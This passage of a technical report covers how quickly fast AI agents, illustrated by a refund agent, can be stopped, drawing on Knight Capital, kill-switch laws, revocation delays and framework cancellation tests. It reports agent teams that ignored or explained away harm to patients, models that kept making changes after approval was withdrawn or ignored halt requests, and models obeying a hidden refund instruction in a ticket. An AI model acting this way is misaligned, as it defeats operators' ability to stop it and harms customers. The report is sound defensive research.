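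Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from.

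Knight's system did not automatically stop orders when positions reached the $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in about a second, so an automatic shutdown at that point could have ended the incident almost immediately. Knight already used automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this program.

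Knight left the decision to stop to people who had no rules for making it. Technology staff looked for the cause while the program was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The refund shop's supervisor needs the same guidance, and permission to stop the agent before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Trying to repair the agent's instructions while it is still paying out money would repeat Knight's mistake.

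### What trading rules require

Knight's lack of controls violated Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both across the whole firm and for each customer. The controls must also catch orders that look wrong in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Brokers must document these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

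Most of Knight's controls applied before orders reached the program that failed. The SEC objected that Knight had no adequate check immediately before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. The shop's block at the payment server is at the equivalent point. Knight's position limits also ignored outstanding orders, which is the same gap as a refund counter that ignores queued refunds.

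The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require firms to apply preset limits to the price, value and volume of orders, and to the number of messages, before anything reaches the market. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. If a trading system repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, it must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The kill function would be less useful to the shop than to a trader, because an order to buy shares may wait in the market for some time and can be withdrawn until it trades, while a card refund leaves almost no time to cancel.

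Regulators are unwilling to rely on someone watching a screen when a program can do serious damage in seconds. That caution applies to refund agents too, although neither set of rules was written for them.

### Can agents supervise one another?

An AI supervisor can read the complaints, which a counter can't do, and react faster than a person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work if the shop just told its 8 existing subagents to monitor each other.

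The researchers gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight programmers). In one job, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the researchers could see how much safety the single agent and the team each gave up to save money.

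With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's software detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Transcripts showed that teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing the software, discovering the harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap.

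Support was weaker in a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps were smaller, from 3 to 17 points, and the agents' checking behavior consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

A company would probably try mutual review first, but it didn't reliably help in either job. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing each other and review by the manager, then repeated each with instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis job, requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it.

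All of this concerns Claude models building software, which is a different task from watching live payment calls. If the pattern carries over, a subagent that sees another issue a strange refund may well treat it as the other agent's responsibility, and a duty to report it to the orchestrator may not change much. One supervising agent with an explicit duty to watch the whole operation and the power to stop it would probably work better.

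Even that agent might share the others' misreading, particularly if it runs on the same model. The shop can allow for this by letting the agent raise an alert or trip the gate, but not raise a limit, cancel a trip or restart the refunds. An agent that is too sensitive will cause needless stops, but if it misses the problem, the counter still trips at 200.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that only handles refunds would probably not count. The Act's starting dates vary by the kind of high-risk system, so a company has to check which date applies to its own. A company with a fast agent would want an automatic trip as well as a stop button.

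The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill now before Congress, would regulate the companies that supply the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. After a serious incident, it could order a shutdown itself. The company would then have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this, for example by audit or inspection. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

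The bill applies only to companies that offer others systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. The refund shop would have no duties under the bill, although the supplier of its model might. An order to that supplier could stop the shop's agent in the middle of its work.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach might not have counted as an incident under the bill, because it began during a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing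 and covers only systems offered to others.

In September, John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a separate bill, his AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single senator can block such a request by objecting, and Rand Paul did so, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

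## How many actions can a fast agent complete after the stop order?

An agent's speed matters as much as the delay in stopping it. A clerk who keeps access for two minutes too long might approve three more refunds, while the shop's 8 subagents could make 4,800 payment calls in the same time.

### Where the time goes

The time from the first wrong refund to the last has five periods. Detection lasts until the counter reaches its limit, and decision lasts until a person or program gives the stop order. The other three periods make up the stopping time: delivery lasts until the order reaches every gate that can refuse a refund, enforcement lasts until every gate starts refusing, and work in progress lasts until refunds that have already passed a gate finish or fail.

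If the stop triggers automatically at 200 wrong refunds, detection takes five seconds with the agent running at full speed, the decision takes almost no time, and delivery takes two seconds. Delivery takes longer if someone has to do it by hand, as with Okta's three-step kill switch. Okta tells administrators who want a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure.

Enforcement is easy to overlook because the sender of a revocation usually can't see it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) lists six facts that people tend to merge into one "revoked" message: (1) the issuer has recorded the revocation, (2) the issuer has queued it, (3) the issuer has received an acknowledgment, (4) the receiver has stored it, (5) every gate is refusing calls, and (6) no further effects have occurred. The first four don't establish the last two, because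 a run in which every gate enforces the revocation is identical, up to the point of storage, to a run in which one gate never receives it.

Work in progress can continue after a shutdown appears complete. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a queued message can still take effect after the controller has revoked the token and seen the program exit.

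### Four limits on late calls

Suppose an agent makes *v* calls a second. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), Vladyslav Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, derives a limit on how many more calls a gate will accept after the stop order, for each of four ways a permission can end.

If the shop waits for a token to expire, the worst case is a token issued just before the stop order. The gate accepts calls for the token's whole lifetime, so the limit is *v* times the lifetime. This assumes the issuer refuses to renew the token.

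If the issuer pushes a revocation message to the gate, the gate accepts calls until the message arrives. The agent can therefore complete a maximum number of actions equal to *v* times the network delay.

A gate can instead query the issuer at fixed intervals to check that the permission is still valid. In the worst case, the stop order comes just after a check. The gate then waits a full interval before the next query, and the response takes time to arrive, so the limit is *v* times the sum of the delay and the interval.

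The issuer can also grant a permission that ends after *n* uses. An agent that has used it *k* times has *n* − *k* calls left, so it can make at most *n* calls after the stop order. To continue, it must request a new permission from the issuer, which refuses because it has received the stop order. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed, since a faster agent only reaches it sooner.

| How the permission ends | Most calls accepted after the stop order | Parakhin's simulation | Refund agent |
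|---|---|---|---|
| Token expires | *v* × lifetime | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 40 × 900 = 36,000 |
| Gate checks periodically | *v* × (delay + interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 | 40 × (2 + 5) = 280 |
| Issuer pushes a revocation | *v* × delay | 100 × 5 = 500 | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Permission runs out of uses | *n* for each permission | 50 | 8 × 25 = 200 |

The last column uses the shop's 15-minute tokens and 2-second message. It also assumes a check every 5 seconds and a 25-use permission for each subagent.

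The figures of 6,000, 2,400, 500 and 50 come from a simulation. Time ran in abstract steps, a single agent made 100 calls per step, and the issuer revoked the agent's permission at the start. Nothing varied at random, so all ten runs gave the same numbers, which matched the formulas exactly. This confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real networks, which lose messages and slow down under load. The comparison also favors periodic checks, because it assumes a delay of 1 step for them and 5 for pushed revocation. With a delay of 5 steps for both, periodic checks would have allowed 2,800 calls.

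Parakhin's banking scenario shows how much the ranking depends on speed. Its agents attempted a call in only about half of the steps. On average, pushed revocation allowed 15 late calls, expiry 30, a 60-use permission 32 and periodic checks 35. Slow agents take a long time to use up 60 calls, so the use limit did little to stop them. Expiry did unusually well because the permissions had only 20 steps left when the issuer revoked them.

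*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker, a program that holds the credentials and changes cloud systems on an agent's behalf, that checked the current revocation status every 5 seconds. After a revocation, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. The formula predicts about the same values if stop orders arrive at random moments between checks.

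### Revocation delays at large providers

Two seconds is fast compared with the large identity and cloud services. The table gives their delays and the number of calls an agent could make during each one at the refund agent's speed.

| Provider and change | Delay | Calls at 40 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra, pushed revocation | Up to 15 minutes | 36,000 |
| Microsoft Entra, change of policy or group | Up to 1 day | 3,456,000 |
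| Google Cloud, change of policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 4,800 to 16,800 or more |
| Google Cloud, change of group | Several minutes, potentially hours | 144,000 for each hour |
| Google, deleted API key | 8 to 23 minutes in tests | 19,200 to 55,200 |
| Google, deleted service account key | About 5 seconds in tests | 200 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), change of policy | A few minutes | 2,400 for each minute |

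Most of these figures come from the providers' own documentation. Microsoft's is for Entra, its sign-in service. The Google Cloud figure is from *Access change propagation*, which adds that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. The AWS source is *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

The figures for deleted Google keys are measurements from *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026). In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The median key worked for about 16 minutes, although Google told users on the deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer be used. Some servers rejected the key long before others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so an agent would probably complete fewer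 calls than the table's maximum. Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it in May 2026 as an urgent bug.

How quickly a credential stops working depends heavily on its type, even within one company. Google's service account keys stopped working in about 5 seconds, while a newer type of key for its Gemini models took about a minute. An administrator who removes an agent from a group may wait hours for a result that revoking the credential would achieve in minutes. When a group or policy change must take effect immediately, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's sessions as well.

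Pushed revocation has also led Microsoft to make tokens last longer. An ordinary Entra token lasts about an hour, but in sessions that accept pushed revocation, it can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this doesn't weaken security, because events can now end a token's validity and its set lifetime matters less. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a revocation never arrives, an agent making 40 calls a second could make about 4 million calls over a 28-hour token's lifetime.

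AWS temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. But AWS checks their permissions at every request, so an administrator can make a live credential useless by removing its permissions. The few minutes a policy change takes to spread therefore matter more than the credential's lifetime.

The shop doesn't have to wait for these services if it blocks the agent at its own payment server, where it controls the delay.

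### When the message is lost

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation is lost near the end of its route. Eight gateways guarded a file store and a database, and two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored and acknowledged each revocation, so the sender saw a success.

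With the link cut, 112 of 225 calls got through and took effect, compared with none when the link was intact. The numbers were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. The experiment shows how much damage such a fault can do while the sender's records look perfect, but not how often such faults occur, since cutting off half of the gateways naturally lets about half of the calls through.

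The researchers also let a live agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, choose its own next steps after the revocation. When all the gateways had received the message, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. When some gateways hadn't received it, the agent made 344 calls, which produced 145 changes to files and data. Refusals seem to have led the agent to give up sooner, while successful calls gave it reasons to continue.

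In the shop, a use limit contains this kind of fault. If the revocation failed to reach the gates that serve four of the subagents, those four could make 18,000 more calls under expiry alone, but at most 100 with 25-use permissions. If the revocation reached no gate, all 8 subagents together could make at most 200 calls instead of 36,000, and at full speed they would reach 200 in five seconds. The stop order would still have to reach the issuer, but not every gate.

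When the revocation message arrives on time, the shop accepts at most 80 late calls, compared with 200 under the use limit alone. The use limit therefore works best as a backup to pushed revocation. At 40 calls a second, the agent uses up its 200 calls in five seconds, so the limit stops it if the message takes longer than that to arrive.

A use limit doesn't limit time, so a subagent that issued one refund an hour could make 25 uses last a whole day. The permission needs an expiry date as well, or a heartbeat that keeps it active. Parakhin also points out that the limit restricts the number of actions but not their harm, so a compromised agent could use its remaining actions to do the most damage. The shop would lose $4,000 on 200 refunds of $20, but $400,000 on 200 refunds of $2,000. A limit on the total amount refunded would cap the loss.

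### One permission, several servers

Something other than the agent must count how many times each permission is used. Suppose the shop runs three copies of its payment server to handle busy days, and each copy keeps its own count. A 25-use permission then works 25 times at each copy, or 75 times in all, so the 8 subagents, with one permission each, could make 600 calls after the stop order.

The copies therefore need a shared counter. Each copy must check the remaining uses and subtract one in an indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies could read "one left" at the same moment and both accept a call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this problem for agents that share a spending or purchase limit. In He and Yu's broker, which ran as three copies with a common database, marking a single-use permission as used typically took 3.2 milliseconds. The shop could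 instead give each copy a fixed share of the uses. That would avoid the shared counter, but a busy copy might run out while another had plenty left.

A shared counter also allows a tighter limit. In the survey's example, a customer wants one item, and an agent passes the job to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Both obey their limits, and the customer gets two items. The shop's limit of 200 late calls is likewise the sum of eight separate allowances of 25. If all 8 subagents shared one 25-use permission, they could make only 25 late calls in total. Renewals would be no more frequent, because 40 calls a second require 1.6 renewals a second in either case. But every call would have to update the same counter, and one busy subagent could leave the others waiting for a renewal.

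The payment server should subtract the use before it sends the refund. If it waited for confirmation, it could send several refunds against the same remaining use. When a call times out, the payment company may have accepted the refund even though the shop never heard back. The survey recommends treating the use as possibly spent until the receiving service confirms what happened. He and Yu's broker follows a similar rule after a crash and counts the permission as used unless it can prove that nothing happened.

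Ordinary software usually handles such retries by sending the same identifier again, so the receiving service can recognize the duplicate. This is less reliable with agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching to another tool. A subagent whose $40 refund timed out might send two $20 refunds under new identifiers, and the payment company would see no sign that it had already paid.

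### Between the check and the payment

The limits so far count the calls that a gate accepts after the stop order, but the shop may also pay refunds that were accepted earlier. Suppose the payment server checks permission only when a refund enters the queue, and each refund then waits 10 seconds. When the stop order comes, 400 refunds are already in the queue, and another 80 join them during the 2 seconds before the revocation arrives. The shop pays all 480, and an instant revocation would have prevented only 80 of them.

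The remedy is for the receiving system to check permission again at the commit point, just as the action's effect becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this commit-time authorization in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. The permission must still be valid and must cover that exact action. For instance, approval to refund one order doesn't cover a refund on another.

A second permission check can miss an unauthorized change if there is a gap between the check and the change. In tests on three small services, Santos-Grueiro invalidated the permission after an early check had succeeded but before the change took place. With a separate recheck, all three services made the unauthorized change. When they checked the permission in the same indivisible step as the change, all three refused it, and they still allowed all 12 legitimate changes in the wider test.

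The model can't close this gap by being careful, because it may have no chance to act. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause. After approval, LangChain carried out all 28 proposed changes without rechecking, and the model had no turn in between. In matched runs, an adapter blocked all 28 by checking permission just before each tool ran.

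A warning does help when it arrives in time. In another test, the owner of a record withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact mid-task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. These newer models responded far better than the ones that ignored Munirathinam's halt requests, although here the instructions stated the rule in advance. A notice still can't help if the revocation comes after the agent last reads any input.

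The shop's commit point is at the payment company, so the shop can't combine its own permission check and the payment into one indivisible step. It can, however, check permission immediately before sending each refund. If the payment company takes a fifth of a second to accept a request, about 8 refunds are on their way at any moment, compared with 400 in the queue. Another 80 go out during the stop message's 2-second delay, so the total after the stop order falls from 480 to 88.

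Santos-Grueiro offers a way to connect two systems that different people control. The approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The receiving system uses up the reservation in the same step that makes the change. The payment company would have to support this. A reservation issued just before the stop order also stays valid until it expires, which is the token-lifetime problem on a smaller scale.

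Very short lifetimes also cause failures. In tests on cloud machines with 16 programs sending requests at once, about 96% of reservations completed within a tenth of a second, and at least 99.69% within three tenths. When one program on a desktop computer did the work of all 16, almost none completed within a tenth of a second. A company therefore has to measure its own delays before choosing a lifetime.

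### Paying for fewer late calls

The extra checks take little time compared with most business processes. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, approving an action, issuing a reservation and using it typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. Santos-Grueiro and Yu's broker added 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to changes in AWS. Most of the added time went into looking up the current state of the system and issuing a fresh credential.

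A subagent that makes 5 payment calls a second, one after another, spends 200 milliseconds on each. Checks that added 50 milliseconds to each call would slow it to 4 calls a second, and no customer waiting for a refund would notice. He and Yu's broker could handle 240 AWS requests a second before AWS began rejecting them, six times what the refund agent needs. A 50-millisecond delay would rule out these checks for software that has to react in microseconds.

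Dependence on the issuer is the more serious drawback. The subagents can usually work through an issuer outage of a few minutes with self-contained 15-minute tokens, but with 25-use permissions they stop within five seconds at full speed. In the cautious design by He and Yu, the broker refused every request once its revocation information was more than 5 seconds old. Santos-Grueiro did not test issuer outages, so the measured delays apply only while everything these systems depend on is working.

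The size of *n* sets the balance. Parakhin estimates the overhead as one renewal for every *n* calls.

| Uses per permission | Most late calls, 8 subagents | Renewals a second at full speed | Time until work stops if the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 1.6 | Up to 5 seconds |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | Up to 1 second |
| 1 | 8 | 40 | Up to a fifth of a second |

If *n* were 5 uses, the limit would be lower than the 80 calls that pushed revocation allows when it works perfectly. A low limit suits refunds, where a needless pause does less harm than a late stop. But a slow issuer can delay legitimate work at each renewal. If those delays became frequent, the staff would soon ask for a larger *n*, so it would be better for the shop to start at 25 and lower the number once the issuer has proved reliable during a holiday rush.

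## Why do parallel actions continue after a framework reports a stop?

The agent's own software can also let refunds through after a stop. Many companies build their harness on an agent framework, a toolkit that runs the agent's steps, saves its progress, and can pause, cancel or time out its work. An operator who pauses or cancels an agent will normally expect no more refunds until somebody resumes it. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully met this expectation.

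### What pausing and canceling do

Khan studied LangChain's framework, LangGraph, most closely. A developer describes the agent's work as a graph of nodes, which are pieces of code such as "look up the order" or "send the refund". In each round, called a superstep, LangGraph runs every ready node in parallel, waits for all of them to finish, and then determines which nodes run next. Other frameworks organize parallel work differently. For example, Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs several tool calls from one model reply at the same time.

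A LangGraph node waits for a person by calling the `interrupt` function. According to LangChain, the function raises a special exception, LangGraph saves the graph's state, and the run waits indefinitely for an answer. When the answer comes, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning rather than from the line where it paused.

When an interrupt pauses a LangGraph run, nodes that are already running continue. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked LangChain's forum how to pause one part of a workflow and was told, without this exception, that an interrupt pauses the run, so the rest can't continue. In *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, another forum user, gui, wanted to stop a parallel branch immediately and learned that LangGraph cancels neighboring nodes when a node fails with an ordinary error, but not when it calls interrupt.

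Canceling an operation doesn't always stop it. In Python, a cancellation can take effect only at the points where asynchronous code gives up control. A payment library that blocks while waiting for a reply has no such points, so developers often run it on a separate thread, which Python can't safely stop from outside. JavaScript can't interrupt a pending operation either. A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock, and LangChain warns in *TimeoutPolicy* that it can't fire while blocking code holds control.

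### Four ways a refund gets out

Khan wrote small test workflows, called probes. Each contains an approval request, a cancellation or a deadline, and an action that leaves a log entry when it takes effect. Scripts replace the language model, so a probe does the same thing every time and any failure comes from the framework. Khan compared the log with what the framework had reported. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

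**A parallel action completes while approval is pending.** Suppose a customer complains about a $400 camera and its $40 case, and a subagent handles both claims in parallel. The camera refund needs approval, so its branch pauses while the other branch issues the case refund. The supervisor then finds that neither item was returned and rejects the request, but the $40 has already been refunded.

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed this test. A faster answer from the supervisor wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that would deliver that answer. Khan tried pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the parallel action went through in all 100 runs.

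Nobody had asked for approval of the case refund. In LangGraph, a developer can put the interrupt inside the refund tool so that every refund waits for its own approval. That's the better design for approvals, but it doesn't help an operator who sees "paused" on a screen and concludes that the agent has stopped.

**An action repeats when the agent resumes.** A node refunds a customer $40 and then asks a supervisor whether to add a $10 voucher. The supervisor agrees, LangGraph restarts the node, and the customer gets a second $40 refund. Khan found this fault in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The three other frameworks Khan tested for this fault passed because they keep the results of completed work.

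LangChain warns developers that a node restarts from the beginning when it resumes after a pause, and advises them to put a payment after the pause or in its own node. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a team on LangChain's forum complained that splitting nodes this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The split is still worthwhile because it avoids paying twice.

A tool can keep running after the framework reports that the run was canceled. For example, an operator might cancel a run while the payment library is waiting on its own thread. The framework reports the cancellation, but the thread continues and the refund goes through a moment later. All five Python frameworks failed to stop the tool when it ran on a thread. Three of them canceled cleanly when the same tool was asynchronous, but LangGraph's JavaScript version failed to stop even an asynchronous tool. Whether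 cancellation works therefore depends on how the developer wrote the payment tool, which an operator can't see from a dashboard.

In Joshi's harness, the command that kept running after a stop ended in all three runs when the harness itself crashed. So killing the process can be more effective than canceling the run, provided the request hasn't left the machine.

**A timed-out tool finishes anyway.** The payment tool has a 10-second time limit, but the payment company takes 12 seconds to process a refund. The framework reports a timeout after 10 seconds, so a clerk refunds the customer by hand. Two seconds later, the agent's refund also goes through. Both versions of LangGraph failed this test, as did Microsoft's framework. The OpenAI SDK avoided the problem by not allowing time limits on blocking tools. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished, so the report was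 accurate, but the caller had to wait past the deadline.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval | Action repeats on resumption | Canceled tool finishes | Timed-out tool finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a thread | No |
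| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes on a thread | Yes, before the timeout is reported |

Khan had to impose the deadline from outside for LangGraph in Python and Microsoft's framework, because the tested versions had no time limit for a whole run. LangGraph added time limits for single nodes in May, according to LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), so Khan's result doesn't directly cover them. These limits probably have the same weakness, because LangGraph rejects a time limit on a blocking node, and LangChain's *fault tolerance* recommends moving the blocking call to a thread, where canceled tools finished anyway.

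To handle such uncertain outcomes, Joshi's harness logs each call before the tool starts. If it finds no result after a crash, it sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". LangChain likewise advises developers to ask the provider what happened before retrying or reversing an action.

### How much still runs after a pause

Hand-written probes might exaggerate a problem by using unusual workflows, so Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. Each had three to eight nodes, with one randomly placed approval gate and one to three actions. All 577 actions in the same superstep as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later supersteps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

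In LangGraph, a pause takes full effect at the end of the current superstep. Suppose the refund shop runs its 8 subagents as nodes in one superstep, and one of them pauses for approval when the others have 10 seconds of work left. At 5 calls a second each, the other seven can send 350 more refunds before the pause takes full effect. If each node handled a single refund, they could send at most seven.

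LangGraph's graceful shutdown, added in May, has the same limit by design. It lets the current superstep finish, then saves the agent's progress. This is useful before a software update, but in the example above, all 8 subagents would keep going and could send 400 refunds. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework that lets developers choose whether to cancel immediately, after the current model reply, or after the current tool calls. CloudWeGo recommends the immediate mode for emergencies.

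### Would a workflow engine solve the problem?

Temporal is an engine for long-running workflows that have to survive crashes. It keeps a journal of completed "activities", its term for steps that can affect the outside world. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal with automatic retries switched off.

When Khan forced Temporal to replay a workflow's entire history, it returned the result recorded in the journal instead of repeating the action. But a parallel action still took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and an activity that had timed out still finished. Canceled activities also finished unless they sent heartbeats (signals repeated at fixed intervals), because Temporal delivers cancellations in response to those signals. This behavior is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't say that waiting in one branch pauses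 the others.

A company can use the journal and keep LangGraph, since Temporal's *LangGraph integration* can run LangGraph nodes as activities. But the retry settings need care. An example in the instructions gives each activity 30 seconds and up to three attempts. If a refund went through each time but the activity timed out, the shop could pay it three times, unless the payment company recognized the repeats.

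### How often does this happen?

The approval failure can occur only when the model puts a risky call and at least one other call in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one risky tool and two harmless lookup tools, and gave each task to five models 100 times. GPT-4o combined the risky call with another call in 14% of the runs in which it called the risky tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%.

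The other three models almost never did so, but that probably had little to do with caution, since they didn't combine calls even when Khan removed the risky tool and left only the lookups. When Khan reached the same model families through other services, the rates were 8% for Llama, 2% for Gemini and zero for DeepSeek. Rates also varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the risky plan in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but never in a transfer task, where Claude produced it in 34 runs.

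Khan then had four models control a real LangGraph workflow on the three tasks that had caused the most trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the risky action took effect during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. Every risky plan led to this result, which was almost inevitable because Khan had put the approval and the action on parallel branches. The experiment shows how often models produce risky plans in these tasks, but not how many companies set up their approvals this way.

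The risk looked smaller on more natural tasks. Khan used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated requests from shop and airline customers. Across 71 replies that contained a write (a call that changes something), neither GPT-4o nor Claude combined the write with a harmless lookup. They tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o put two or more writes into 9 of its 52 replies that contained a write, while Claude never did. Combining writes is worse than combining a write with a lookup, because approving or rejecting one write doesn't stop the others.

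Whether a model issues several actions in one reply depends partly on the task. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do two independent things, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it put both actions in one reply in all 500 runs. A refund agent that also writes to the customer does this kind of work. An attacker can also trigger parallel actions. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

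Public bug reports confirm that some of these failures happen outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 direct reports from users of LangGraph and LlamaIndex: six of repeated work, two of work that continued after cancellation, and five of approval requests that went wrong in parallel branches. None of those five users reported an action taking effect during the pause, although a user who didn't check could have missed one.

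All of this makes the everyday rate hard to estimate, and several of the tested models are now old. Khan argues that the risk should be judged by its severity, as it is for an interlock on dangerous machinery, but safety engineers normally consider frequency as well. The shop might reasonably accept the risk of one stray $40 refund, but it shouldn't accept the risk of a pause that lets seven subagents carry on or a cancel button that doesn't cancel.

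### A gate outside the framework

Khan gives a logical argument that frameworks can't fix the approval problem without a tradeoff. If branches can act in parallel and an approval request pauses only its own branch, there are three possibilities. The framework can make every other action wait its turn, which sacrifices the parallel work. It can let actions take effect during the pause. Or something outside the branches' schedule can check each action just before it takes effect.

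Khan's program SoundGate takes the last approach. It runs as a separate process, and a short piece of code around each tool, called a wrapper, asks it for permission before acting. The request identifies the run and the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through its rules in a fixed order:

1. If someone has canceled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
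3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A fence is a rule at the receiving end that refuses any work carrying a retired permission. Refusing all work from a canceled run is one example. A thread that survives cancellation can keep running, but the gate refuses its refund when it tries to send it. The gate also refuses late work after a timeout if the operator or the harness cancels the run as well. The shop would mark the refunds for the camera and its case as needing approval. The gate would then hold both while lookups on other branches continued.

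Canceling a run also discards the actions SoundGate is holding for approval. This prevents the problem Joshi describes, in which an approval request stays on screen after a stop and a late click on "Allow" runs the step.

SoundGate detects duplicates by an identifier, which Khan suggests building from something stable, such as the order number. If the framework generates a new identifier whenever it restarts a node, the gate will treat a repeated refund as new. The order number alone would be too broad, because a customer who returned two items a week apart might not get the second refund, assuming both went through the same run. The shop would do better to include the item in the identifier too.

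In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks, without changes to the frameworks. It also reduced leaks in the live runs from 215 to zero. Khan built both the tests and the gate, so an independent trial would be useful. But the result follows fairly directly from the design, because a wrapped action can't happen until the gate releases it.

### What the gate costs and what Khan proved

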